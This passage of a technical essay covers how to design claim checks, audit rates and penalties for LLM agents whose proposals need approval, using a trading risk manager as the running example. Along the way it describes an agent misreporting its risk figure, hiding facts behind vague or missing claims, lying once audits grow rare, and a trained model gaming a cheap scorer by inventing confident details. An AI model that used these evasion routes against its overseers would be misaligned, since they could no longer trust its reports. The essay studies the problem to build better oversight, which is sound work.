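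The inexact bids are weak evidence of strategic lying, because they averaged about 89 and a winner pays the same price for any bid above the runner-up's. The checking program could not have caught a strategic lie, since the agent's true value appeared only in its private prompt and a bid of 75 is as valid in form as a bid of 90. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that manipulation in valid messages would go unnoticed.

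In the bargaining game, the checks made results more consistent but hardly better on average. Each result is the share of the best joint outcome that the agents reached. For the smaller model, the standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083, while the average rose only from 0.758 to 0.782. For the larger model, the average fell from 0.835 to 0.828.

The validator can check whether a message is true only if it has a record from someone other than the sender, as in PCM. Even then, it can check only the statements that the designer turned into claims.

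### True claims about a bad trade

A proposal can pass every check and still be bad if the agent that wrote it left the fact that matters out of its claims. The trader's message about the airline shares is an example. Suppose the firm owns 500 of these shares and measures risk as the loss that a position exceeds on only one day in a hundred. The firm could reduce its exposure in two ways.

The figures below are invented. A firm owns 500 shares. With trade A, it sells 450 of them. With trade B, it keeps them all and sells 1,000 call options, each of which obliges it to sell one share at an agreed price if the buyer asks. For small price changes, each option's price moves 0.45 times as much as the share's, so the options also offset 450 shares. But if a takeover bid makes the share price jump above the agreed price, the firm has to deliver 1,000 shares and owns only 500. If the share price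 ends up 3 units above the agreed price, the missing 500 shares cost the firm 1,500 units.

| | Trade A: sell shares | Trade B: sell options |
|---|---|---|
| Risk figure (limit 100) | 96 | 96 |
| Net delta after the trade | 50 | 50 |
| Reduces exposure to airline shares | Yes | Yes |
| Average gain on 99 ordinary days | 2 | 4 |
| Average loss on the worst day in 100 | 120 | 1,500 |
| Average result per day | +0.78 | −11.04 |

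The risk manager should approve trade A and reject trade B, but the trader makes the same claims about both, and all of them are true. Even if the risk manager checked every claim on every trade, trade B would pass and the trader would never be penalized for a false claim. The designer has to add a claim, such as the loss if the share price jumps by 20%, and have the risk system calculate it.

Kadaboina and Ghosh both leave the problem of choosing a suitable rule or test outside their protocols. In Kadaboina's example, an insurance agent quotes an applicant a price based on the applicant's low debt, good credit score and lack of recent claims. A program can confirm these three facts, the wording of the pricing policy and the application of the rule. The regulator still has to decide whether the rule is sensible. Ghosh points out that a test command can select no tests and still report success,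 so the receiver has to decide in advance which sets of tests it will accept.

The gap can also distort measurements of a protocol's success. Bańka and Chudziak counted an approval as bad when the trade broke one of the stated limits, so approving trade B would count as good. A low rate of bad approvals therefore shows that the agents kept to the limits, but it is little evidence of whether the limits were right.

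### Finding what the claims leave out

A designer can look for such gaps before the system goes live and again once it has a history.

1. List the ways in which an approved action could do harm, before looking at what data is available. Someone who did not write the claims should do this. For a trade, the list might include a sudden price jump, a buyer that fails to pay, a position that nobody wants to buy, and several small trades that add up to a large one.
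2. For each harm, find the claim that would be false if the harm were present. If there isn't one, the list of claims has a gap. Two trades in the same shares with a risk of 90 each both pass a limit of 100 per trade, so the firm also needs a claim about the total.
3. Try to build a bad proposal whose claims are all true. A person or an LLM can suggest trades, while a program checks the claims and a simulation estimates the losses. Trade B would turn up quickly in a simulation that included price jumps.
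4. Go back over approved proposals that turned out badly. Suppose that 12 of 200 approved trades led to large losses. If 3 of them had a false claim, better auditing might have stopped those. In the other 9, every claim was true, and the designer should look for what they have in common that the successful trades lack.
5. Close each gap. If an independent record exists, or another program can produce one, add a claim. If not, limit the action itself with a smaller maximum size or a shorter permission, or send such cases to a person.

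The designer should repeat the search whenever the trader's model changes, since a new model may find trades that the old one never proposed. The designer should also avoid adding a claim for every conceivable harm, because each added claim gives honest proposals another way to fail and makes a random audit less likely to check any particular claim. If an audit checks one claim at random, going from four claims to eight cuts each claim's chance of being checked from a quarter to an eighth.

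## Deciding what to accept when a claim is missing or unchecked

Once the designer has chosen the claims, the validator needs a rule for deciding based on them, including when a claim is missing or unaudited. The table shows Bańka and Chudziak's rule for proposals near the limits.

| Result of the audit | All required claims present | A required claim missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Accept | Reject |
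| Failed | Reject | Reject |
| Inconclusive | Reject | Reject |
| Skipped | Accept if the claims, taken as stated, satisfy the limits | Reject |

*Conservative acceptance* is the name for this rule of rejecting by default.

Their description doesn't settle the top right cell, because the validator is meant to accept when the audit passes but reject when a claim is missing. An audit of one random claim could find the trader's delta correct and pass a trade whose risk claim is blank, so the rejection rule has to take priority.

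The exception for proposals well inside the limits saves work on harmless trades, but it may depend on figures the trader supplied. Suppose it covers any reported risk of 80 or less. A trader whose true risk is 108 but who reports 99 still has to make all the other claims and may face an audit. If it reports 80 instead, it avoids the other claims, and if the exception also skips the audit, it avoids any chance of a penalty. Reporting even less gains it nothing more, so a cluster of reports at 79 and 80 is a warning sign.

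The risk manager can prevent this by taking the figure from the risk system. If that is impractical for every trade, it can audit trades that use the exception as often as it audits other trades. It can also refuse the exception to any order whose size and type suggest a risk near 100. In Bańka and Chudziak's tests, some trades without claims got through this way, but none did when the risk manager audited every proposal.

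### When caution is right

Let *G* be the validator's gain from accepting a good proposal and *H* the harm from accepting a bad one, with rejection worth zero. If a proposal is good with probability *x*, accepting it is worth *xG* − (1 − *x*)*H* on average. This is zero or more when

*x* ≥ *H* / (*G* + *H*).

With the first section's payoffs of +1 and −3, this gives the same threshold of ¾. With *G* = 1 and *H* = 9, the validator needs a probability of at least 0.9.

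Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposals are good. That share is below the 0.9 threshold for acceptance, and accepting all 100 would gain 80 and lose 180. Now suppose the validator requires claims, and that every good proposal produces passing claims but only a quarter of bad ones do. Then 80 good proposals and 5 bad ones pass, so a proposal that passes has an 80/85, or about 0.94, chance of being good. The validator should therefore accept the proposals that pass, which gains 80 and loses 45.

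The odds that a proposal is good start at 4 to 1, and the validator needs 9 to 1, so passing claims must multiply the odds by at least 2.25. Here good proposals produce passing claims four times as often as bad ones, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. The validator could still reach 9 to 1 if bad proposals passed up to 44% of the time.

When honest agents often fail to meet a requirement, the validator loses good proposals and the claims become weaker evidence. If only half of the good proposals can include the required claims, the validator loses the other half, and good proposals include the claims only twice as often as bad ones. The odds that a proposal with complete claims is good are then only 8 to 1, so the validator should reject even those proposals.

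The figure of a quarter depends on audits and penalties that keep false claims rare. Without them, a trader that lies whenever lying benefits it would get every bad proposal accepted, and the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

Rejecting proposals that lack claims can also be a mistake when the harm is small. In the case where half of the good proposals lack claims, the silent group contains 40 good proposals and 15 bad ones, so 73% are good. The validator should reject them when *H* = 9, but when *H* = 2 the threshold is only 67%, and rejecting them by default would forgo a net gain of 10.

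Rejecting a proposal after an inconclusive audit needs a different justification. If the risk system fails equally often for good and bad trades, a failure to complete the check is no evidence about the trade, and a trade that stood at 0.94 before the audit stays at 0.94. The reason to reject is that the trader may be able to cause the failure, for instance by citing a record that no longer exists. A validator that logs the cause of each failure can repeat the check when its own systems were at fault and reject the proposal when the claim was at fault. Bańka and Chudziak also treat an audit with a budget of zero as inconclusive, so a validator with no budget left would reject honest and dishonest proposals alike.

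### Why silence counts against the agent

The unravelling argument in the first section explains why a validator can treat a missing claim as bad news, and it also applies to vague claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as little as they like, but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

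Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. A trader at 96 would likewise lose its approval by leaving out the risk figure, so a trade that arrives without one probably breaks the limit.

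In Grossman's model, a law that requires disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because a seller already does worse by staying silent. A fixed list of required claims would also be redundant if the trader could not lie, always had the evidence, and faced a risk manager that drew the right conclusion from silence. A designer can seldom count on all three conditions, so the list is useful.

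Full disclosure also depends on how many responses the buyer can choose from. Milgrom's salesman earns more with every extra unit sold, so he benefits from any improvement in the buyer's opinion. A trader has no such reason to be precise when the risk manager can only approve or reject. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies this kind of case, where the sender may be able to withhold information because the receiver has few options.

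Suppose all risks between 90 and 101 are equally likely, the limit is 100, and every trader in that range truthfully reports "between 90 and 101". Ten-elevenths of these trades comply, which is just over the threshold of 0.9, so a risk manager that decides by the probability of compliance approves them all. The trader at 96 has no reason to say more, and the trades between 100 and 101 are approved even though no trader has made a false statement. A rule that demands the exact figure and compares it with the limit prevents this.

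Effort is a weaker excuse for not making a claim. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost prevents full disclosure only when it outweighs the benefit. Filling in four fields is a very small burden for an LLM agent compared with losing a trade.

### When some false claims get through

If the trader can lie, a claim of 96 no longer proves that the risk is 96, so the risk manager has to weigh it by how often bad trades come with the same claim. In practice, some lies are easier to tell than others. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies agents who can make only certain false reports, and which ones they can make depends on the truth.

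They asked when the *revelation principle* still holds. According to this principle, if a designer can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, it can also achieve that outcome with rules under which every agent does best by reporting the truth. The principle holds when any agent can make any report, but it can fail when checks rule out only some lies.

Suppose the risk manager audits every trade, but its check misses any error of 5 or less. If it accepts reports up to the limit of 100, traders can understate their risk and have trades of up to 105 accepted. If it accepts only reports of up to 95, a trader with a risk of 100 can report 95 and be accepted, while a trader with a risk of 101 cannot report less than 96 without being caught, so it is rejected. Every decision would be correct if all traders understated their risk by as much as they could, but a trader that honestly reported 98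 would have a compliant trade rejected. A rule that relies on true reports cannot do as well, because it would have to accept a report of 100, which a trader with a risk of 104 could also send.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) gives the condition that fails here: if one agent can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first must be able to pass for the third. A trader at 105 can report 100, and a trader at 100 can report 95, but a trader at 105 cannot report 95. Without this condition, finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and all agents want the same one, as when every trader wants approval.

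The designer can avoid the problem by ensuring that agents can hide evidence but not invent it. The condition then holds, because an agent that can hide one record and then another can also hide both. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies such a setting and suggests that it may explain why institutions use simple cut-offs. The signed logs in the previous section largely limit an agent to hiding evidence. Comparing the risk system's own figure with the limit, as that section advised, avoids the problem altogether.

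### When an honest agent has no evidence

An agent's silence is also weaker evidence against it when some agents have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In Dye's model, as summarised in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the sender may have no evidence, and a sender that has some can pretend to have none. Because a sender cannot prove that it has no evidence, the receiver cannot tell ignorance from concealment.

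Suppose the risk system is down for one trade in five, whether or not the trade complies, and the trader cannot falsify the risk figure. A trader with a bad figure withholds it and blames the system.

| Out of 100 trades | Shows a figure | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 64 | 16 |
| Over the limit | 0 | 20 |

Of the 36 silent trades, 16 (44%) comply. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the risk manager is right to reject them all, although the firm then loses a fifth of its compliant trades. More frequent failures would not change that decision, because only 80% of the silent trades would comply even if the system never worked. But if the harm were only half the gain, the threshold would be one third, and the risk manager would do better to accept all the silent trades, including those from traders that knew they were over the limit.

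Old evidence causes a similar problem. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), each agent has an exact observation of something that keeps changing, and agents differ only in how old their observations are. If certifying an observation has any cost, agents with fresh observations certify them and agents with old enough ones stay silent. A missing risk figure may therefore mean that the trader last had access to the risk system an hour ago.

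The best remedy is to let the agent prove that it has no evidence. If the risk system logs its own failures, only an honest trader can attach the log entry. The risk manager can then wait and ask again, or pass the trade to a person. If that person always judged correctly, reviewing the 36 silent trades would recover 16 good ones, which is worthwhile if each review costs less than 44% of the gain from a good trade.

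Accepting an excuse for missing evidence also gives the trader a reason not to look for any. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender chooses how much evidence to acquire, and making that choice visible backfires because it lets the sender commit to acquiring less. It is safer to have the risk system calculate a figure for every order, whether or not the trader asks for one.

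Some designers may want to penalise silence as well as reject it, but economists disagree about whether this works. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye found in 2017 that higher damages for withholding information can reduce disclosure. A buyer that expects compensation for hidden bad news can pay more when the seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. Some call this an insurance effect. *Damages and Materiality* itself predicts that higher damages can push a firm towards full disclosure sooner.

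The trading firm should keep the penalty out of the risk manager's payoff. If the penalty let the risk manager recover 6 of the 9 units lost on a bad trade, its approval threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, and it would gain by approving trades that came with no claims.

### Checking one fact out of two

A validator may have complete claims but be able to check only some of them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of two facts and cannot punish lies. The speaker knows both facts and wants the listener to accept in every case.

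In their first example, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the two numbers add up to at least 1. For a trade, the numbers could be scores for how far the risk and the delta are inside their limits, if the firm were willing to accept a lower score on one for a higher score on the other. They compare three rules.

| Rule | Chance of a wrong decision |
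|---|---|
| Ignore the speaker, check the first number and accept if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both numbers, check one at random and accept if the report of it is true | 1/4 |
| Ask the speaker to show one number of at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

The cut-off of 2/3 balances two kinds of mistake. With a cut-off *z* above 1/2, the listener rejects justified requests in which neither number reaches *z*, such as 0.6 and 0.6. The chance of this is (2*z* − 1)²/2. The listener also wrongly accepts requests in which one number reaches *z* but the other is too small, such as 0.7 and 0.1. The chance of this is (1 − *z*)². The total is lowest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

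Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better, whatever messages it allows and however it randomises its checks. Their proof considers speakers in groups of three. For example, the first speaker has 0.6 and 0.6, the second has 0.6 and 0.3, and the third has 0.3 and 0.6. Only the first speaker's request is justified. The other two can say anything the first speaker says to win acceptance, and each passes if the listener checks the number it shares with the first. The listener must therefore either reject the first speaker or accept one of the others, so the probabilities of a mistake on the three speakers add up to at least 1. Enough of these triples fit into the range of possible cases, without overlapping, to force an error rate of at least 1/6.

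Random checks do help in some other problems. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts and the request is justified when at least two are true. Under the best rule, the speaker names two facts as true and the listener checks one of them at random. This rule errs in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

These error rates count both kinds of mistake equally. With *G* = 1 and *H* = 9, the best cut-off for showing one number rises from 2/3 to 10/11. If the speaker's better number is exactly 10/11, the request is justified with probability 0.9, the same threshold as before. The listener now accepts fewer than 2% of unjustified requests, but also rejects about two-thirds of the justified ones.

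A penalty for a detected lie would make the random check the best of the three rules. Without a penalty, a speaker with an unjustified request can report one number truthfully and lie about the other, which works half the time. A penalty larger than the gain from acceptance removes the incentive to lie, so false reports stop and the rule makes no mistakes. A designer with a credible penalty should ask for all the claims and audit at random. If the penalty isn't credible, perhaps because it has no effect on what the agent's training or instructions push it to do, the designer may do better to demand one strong fact and check it every time.

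### Fewer and vaguer claims

A trader at 108 can also try to win approval without lying, by leaving out the risk claim or reporting "under 120" or "between 90 and 110". An audit will find nothing false in any of these. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that such selective or vague reporting may be why failed audits need not become more common when the reward for approval rises. A steady rate of failed audits is therefore poor evidence that the trader has stayed honest.

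Grossman's buyers respond to a vague claim by assuming the worst value that fits it. "Between 90 and 110" then counts as 110, and the trade fails. The acceptance rule has to test this worst value, because an audit that only checks whether the true figure lies in the stated range will pass the claim. Phrases like "prudently sized" should count as no claim. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it is unclear what "best" means.

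If the agent chooses which claims to report, it can hide how bad the others are. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman shows the most favourable items. Suppose the firm has eight measures of risk and the trader may report any three. The risk manager can infer that the other five are no better than the worst of the three, but it cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

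A fixed list of required claims deals with both problems if the designer follows four rules.

- The designer chooses the claims, and every proposal of the same type needs the same ones.
- Each measurement is a single figure. If a range is unavoidable, the program uses its less favourable end.
- Extra claims cannot make up for a missing one.
- The agent may enter "not available" only with a log record from the system that should have produced the figure. The validator then delays the decision or passes it to a person.

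The list makes omissions visible. Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". No program can verify that about an LLM agent, but checking for a blank required field is easy to automate. This works only for facts on the list, so an agent under pressure may shift to proposals with faults the list doesn't cover, like the options trade in the previous section. Whenever the reward for approval rises, the designer should check for this shift by comparing losses on approved trades before and after the change.

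## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

The acceptance rule stops the trader from leaving out its risk claim, but a trader at 108 can still falsely claim to be within the limit. The trader's incentive to do this depends on the gain *V* if the risk manager accepts the misreport, the penalty *L* if an audit catches it, and the detection probability *p*.

A trader that lies gains *V* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so a lie is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. A trader that admits to 108, or withdraws the trade, gets zero. Lying therefore stops paying when (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* ≤ 0, which rearranges to

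*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*).

The table applies this to the three combinations of gain and penalty that Bańka and Chudziak tried. They audited 30% of proposals in those runs, so the last column uses *p* = 0.3, the highest value that rate allows.

| Gain *V* | Penalty *L* | Lowest *p* that deters | Average value of a lie at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | +1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.5 |

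Only the last combination deters a trader that calculates its payoff, though an LLM may not calculate it at all.

Bańka and Chudziak also count the effort of writing the proposal. If a false proposal takes effort *C*₁ and an honest one *C*₀, their payoffs give the condition *p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* − *C*₁ + *C*₀, so a lie that takes more effort needs less auditing. They print the two effort terms with the opposite signs, which looks like a mistake, because lies that take more effort would then need more auditing. The terms matter little in practice. With *V* = 1 and *L* = 2, a lie that takes 0.03 more effort than the truth lowers the required audit rate from 0.333 to 0.323.

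The payoff from honesty can matter much more. Suppose the trader at 108 can cut the trade to a compliant size and still gain 0.4. Lying must then yield more than 0.4 instead of more than zero, so the threshold falls from 0.33 to (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2. If the trader instead loses 0.5 under its instructions for every trade it fails to place, the payoff from honesty is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.5. A designer should check for such instructions before adding more audits.

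### Margins and the size of the gain

At the threshold audit rate, an agent earns the same by lying as by being honest. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents break such ties in whatever way is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, a report of "high" pays an agent 2 and a report of "low" pays 1. A false "high" costs the agent 4 if an audit finds it, half the agents are truly high, and each audit costs the auditor 1. The tie occurs at an audit rate of ¼. By their formulas, the auditor earns almost 1.875 per agent just above that rate but only 0.25 at it. At a rate of 0.35, the auditor still earns 1.825. Auditing slightly too little reduces the auditor's earnings far more than auditing slightly too much, so a designer should base the rate on the highest plausible gain from lying and add a margin.

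Gains also differ between trades. With a fixed penalty of 2, the detection probability must be 0.33 for a trade that gains the trader 1, but 0.8 for a trade that gains 8. If the penalty is always twice the gain, 0.33 is enough for both. Das and colleagues mention real fines of both kinds. China's export control authority charges five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the whole turnover counts as gain and the exporter keeps it even when caught, detecting between a tenth and a fifth of cases is enough. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to 100 dollars. For a 5-dollar toll and the full fee, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%, and it would rise with the toll.

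Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the auditor in their model. Audits in that model are always correct, but a heavy penalty is less attractive when an audit might wrongly fail an honest agent.

### When an audit checks only some of the claims

The audit rate *q* equals the detection probability only if every audit finds every lie. An audit that checks *B* of *n* claims, chosen at random, can miss the false one. If *k* claims are false and the checks themselves are accurate,

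*p* = *q* × [1 − C(*n* − *k*, *B*) / C(*n*, *B*)],

where C(*n*, *B*) is the number of ways to choose *B* claims out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that every claim the audit happens to pick is true.

The following figures are for four claims, an audit rate of 0.3 and a gain of 1. The penalty needed is *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which comes from solving the deterrence condition for *L*.

| Claims checked per audit | *p*, one false claim | Penalty needed | *p*, two false claims | Penalty needed |
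|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 12.3 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 2.3 |

A trader at 108 whose trade really is a hedge, with an acceptable delta, needs only one false claim. If each audit checks one claim and the penalty is 2, the trader gains 0.925 − 0.15 = 0.775 on average from lying, so the audits remove less than a quarter of the gain. Bańka and Chudziak recorded few bad approvals with one check per audit and attribute this to deterrence, but given these figures, it is doubtful that a trader who weighed the expected payoff would have been deterred.

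Raising the audit rate may not be enough. Even if the risk manager audits every trade, checking one of four claims detects a single false one with a probability of only 0.25, which deters the lie only if the penalty is at least three times the gain. Asking for each fact in two forms doesn't raise that probability if the manager still checks only one claim, because two of the eight claims are then false.

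For a given number of checks, the designer can audit many proposals lightly or a few thoroughly. With one false claim, *p* is *qB*/*n*, so both options give the same *p*. For example, checking all four claims on 30% of proposals and checking two claims on 60% both take 1.2 checks per proposal and give a *p* of 0.3. With two false claims, *p* rises to 0.5 under the lighter audits but stays at 0.3 under the thorough ones. Thorough audits make more sense when starting an audit takes a lot of work, for instance because a person has to open the file.

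Random audits are unnecessary when a program can quickly look up the true figure for every trade, because lies then never succeed and even a tiny penalty leaves a lying agent worse off. The calculations in this section are for claims that take much longer to check, such as a loss estimate that requires an hour of simulation.

### Why random audits can be the best policy

The deterrence condition is a simple case of the one in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 analysis. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get from other activities. Offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, but their basic motivation need not differ. Because this assumption requires no theory of character, the model is easy to apply to software agents.

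Becker asked how much enforcement is worth paying for. The same question arises when one side of a contract can learn the facts only at a cost. The economists Ravikumar and Zhang credit Robert Townsend's 1979 work with the framework for studying this problem, *costly state verification*. In the trading firm, the state is the true risk and the cost is that of running the simulation.

Once *p* is above the threshold, more audits add work without changing what the trader does. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, auditing a quarter of trades in full deters a calculating trader just as well as auditing all of them. The audited trades have to be chosen at random, because if the risk manager audited every fourth trade, the trader could lie on the other three.

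In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied a government that redistributes income and must pay to observe a taxpayer's true income. They found that, in very general circumstances, the government should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers whose reports prove true.

The reward is useful when the penalty cannot go higher. Suppose the trader receives 1 whenever an audit confirms its report, including a truthful report of 108. Honestly reporting a bad trade then earns *p* on average instead of zero, and the threshold audit rate becomes *V*/(*V* + *L* + 1). With *V* = 1 and *L* = 2, it falls from 0.33 to 0.25. But the risk manager now has to audit trades it would reject anyway. The trader can also collect rewards by submitting hopeless trades with truthful claims, so the designer would have to limit how many proposals it may send.

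### What an LLM agent can lose

In a simulation, the penalty can be a number in the prompt, but in real use it has to affect either the model's behaviour or someone who can change that behaviour.

A *deposit* works in the second way. The trader's operator puts up money with each proposal and forfeits it if an audit finds a false claim. The model itself loses nothing, but the operator has a reason to choose a more truthful model or rewrite the instructions. Deposits are simple to enforce because the validator already holds the money, but they tie up capital. In the table above, with one check per audit, the deposit must be 12.3 times the gain from a trade.

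An operator may therefore ask to cover many open trades with one deposit. This is risky because the trader can lie on all of them and still lose only one deposit. Suppose the deposit is 12.3, just enough to make one lie break even, and the trader lies on ten trades at once. It gains 9.25 on average from the lies that pass. Audits have a 54% chance of catching at least one lie, so the trader's average loss from the deposit is about 6.7. The ten lies together therefore earn it about 2.6 on average. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate deposit for each open trade.

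*Lost future business* needs no money up front. Suppose the trader proposes one trade a day, half of its trades comply, and each approval earns it 1, so honest trading earns 0.5 a day on average. Suppose also that each day's earnings count for 0.9 as much as the previous day's, perhaps because there is a 10% chance every day that the firm stops using this trader. The future after today is then worth

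0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5.

If the firm permanently excludes a trader after one detected lie, *L* is 4.5 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. The next table gives results under other assumptions.

| What follows a detected lie | Weight on the next day | Future earnings lost | Lowest *p* that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
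| Five-day suspension | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| Permanent exclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Permanent exclusion, on the trader's last day | – | 0 | 1 |

The loss also depends on how much honest trading earns. If the acceptance rule is so strict that honest trading earns only 0.2 a day, future trading is worth 1.8 and the threshold doubles to 0.36. Rejecting good proposals therefore wastes trades and also weakens this penalty.

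A trust score is a milder penalty, since a detected lie reduces an agent's future business without ending it. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), a study of negotiating partners that doesn't involve LLMs, partners estimate an agent's pass rate as (passes + 1)/(audits + 2) and set trust at 1 − 0.05^(pass rate). An agent with no history starts at 0.78 and drops to 0.63 if it fails its first audit. An agent that has passed eight audits and fails the ninth drops only from 0.93 to 0.91. Because averaging over past audits punishes an established agent so lightly, the design also needs the separate penalty it imposes for each detected misreport.

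The third kind of penalty is a *lower reward in training*. Reinforcement learning scores a model's responses and adjusts the model so that responses with high scores become more likely. A developer who subtracts points for detected lies changes the model's behaviour directly, even if the penalty is never described to the model. Only someone who can train the proposer can use this penalty, and only before or between deployments.

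### Agents with little to lose

A penalty cannot exceed what the agent or its operator has at stake. If that amount is *A* and the gain from a lie is *V*, the detection probability must be at least *V*/(*V* + *A*), however large the fine in the rules. If a trader can lose only a tenth of what it gains from a lie, the detection probability must be at least 0.91. Agents with little at stake are easy to create. An operator can open a new account for each batch of trades, and an agent that has no deposit and will be replaced tomorrow has no future business to protect.

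Reducing the gain from misreporting is often the easiest remedy. Under the condition, the largest safe gain *V* is *pA*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.43 times what the agent can lose (*A*) when the detection probability *p* is 0.3. New accounts could therefore start with small trades, and the firm could raise the limit as they build up a deposit or a record worth keeping.

### Agents with good records

Bańka and Chudziak propose studying an audit rate that falls towards zero as an agent builds a reputation for truthful claims. They expect the reputation to replace audits as the deterrent against misreporting.

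The prospect of future business can deter a trader from lying only while a lie might still put that business at risk. Suppose the trader's future business is worth 4.5, an undetected lie gains it 1, and each audit checks every claim. At an audit rate of 0.3, a lie is worth 0.7 − 1.35 = −0.65. At 0.1, it is worth 0.9 − 0.45 = +0.45, and with no audits the trader keeps the whole gain. A trader that plans ahead would therefore be honest until audits became rare and then start lying.

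If a good record also lets the trader propose trades that gain it 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.18 to 9/13.5, or 0.67, just as the audit rate falls. An operator can also replace the model behind an account overnight, so the record may not describe the agent now using it. If the new model lies on every trade, the risk manager will catch it after about three lies on average when the detection probability is 0.3, but after about fifty when it is 0.02.

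A good record can justify a lower audit rate, but the rate should not fall below the threshold plus a margin. The designer should restore the full rate after a change of model or a jump in the size of trades.

### Whether rare heavy fines can replace frequent audits

The deterrence condition seems to allow fewer audits if the penalty is higher. Suppose an undetected lie gains the agent 1. The expected value of lying is zero if half of all lies are detected and the penalty is 1, or if one in a hundred is detected and the penalty is 99. The second policy needs a fiftieth of the audits.

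For offenders who are neutral about risk, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is to lower the probability of punishment almost to zero and raise the fine to match. A rare, heavy fine is an even stronger deterrent for offenders who dislike risk, while those who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to the size of the fine. Becker cites the belief, common among people with judicial experience, that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and state data on seven felonies that usually supported this belief. In the model, this means that offenders on balance like risk. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

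It is unclear which of Becker's cases an LLM agent resembles, and a trader with only 5 at stake cannot lose 99. In training, however, a developer can subtract any number of points. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses such penalties to compare fines of equal average size.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write responses that score well with a cheap scoring model. Models trained this way tend to exploit the scorer's errors, and this one learned, among other things, to invent confident details about things that don't exist. Wang and colleagues call the unearned part of a score *rent*. They measure it as the cheap model's score minus the average score from two stronger models, which they treat as the ground truth. Collecting rent is equivalent to getting a misreport accepted.

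In each run, most responses received the cheap score as their reward. The rest were chosen at random for audit and received the stronger models' score minus a fine for each unit of rent above a tolerance. Audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% were paired with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit, respectively, so the average fine across all responses was always 1 per unit. Two LLM judges then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before this training. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they preferred the new answer.

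| Training condition | Responses audited | Fine per unit of rent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 0.666 |
| Rare, heavy fines | 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 |
| Frequent, light fines | 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 0.680 |
| Targeted audits | 8% | 20 | 0.731 |
| Stronger score for every response | 100% | 0 | 0.757 |

Frequent light fines did better than rare heavy ones. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. But almost all of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and there were only three runs at each rate. The heavy fines cut the share of the score gain that the stronger models did not confirm from 41% to 20%, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers.

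Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training. Each step used 512 responses, of which about ten were audited at the 2% rate. At the start of training, only about one in ten responses had enough rent to incur a fine, so a typical early step had about one fined response, compared with about ten at the 20% rate. When a heavy fine occurred, it dominated the step. The most negative training signal was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

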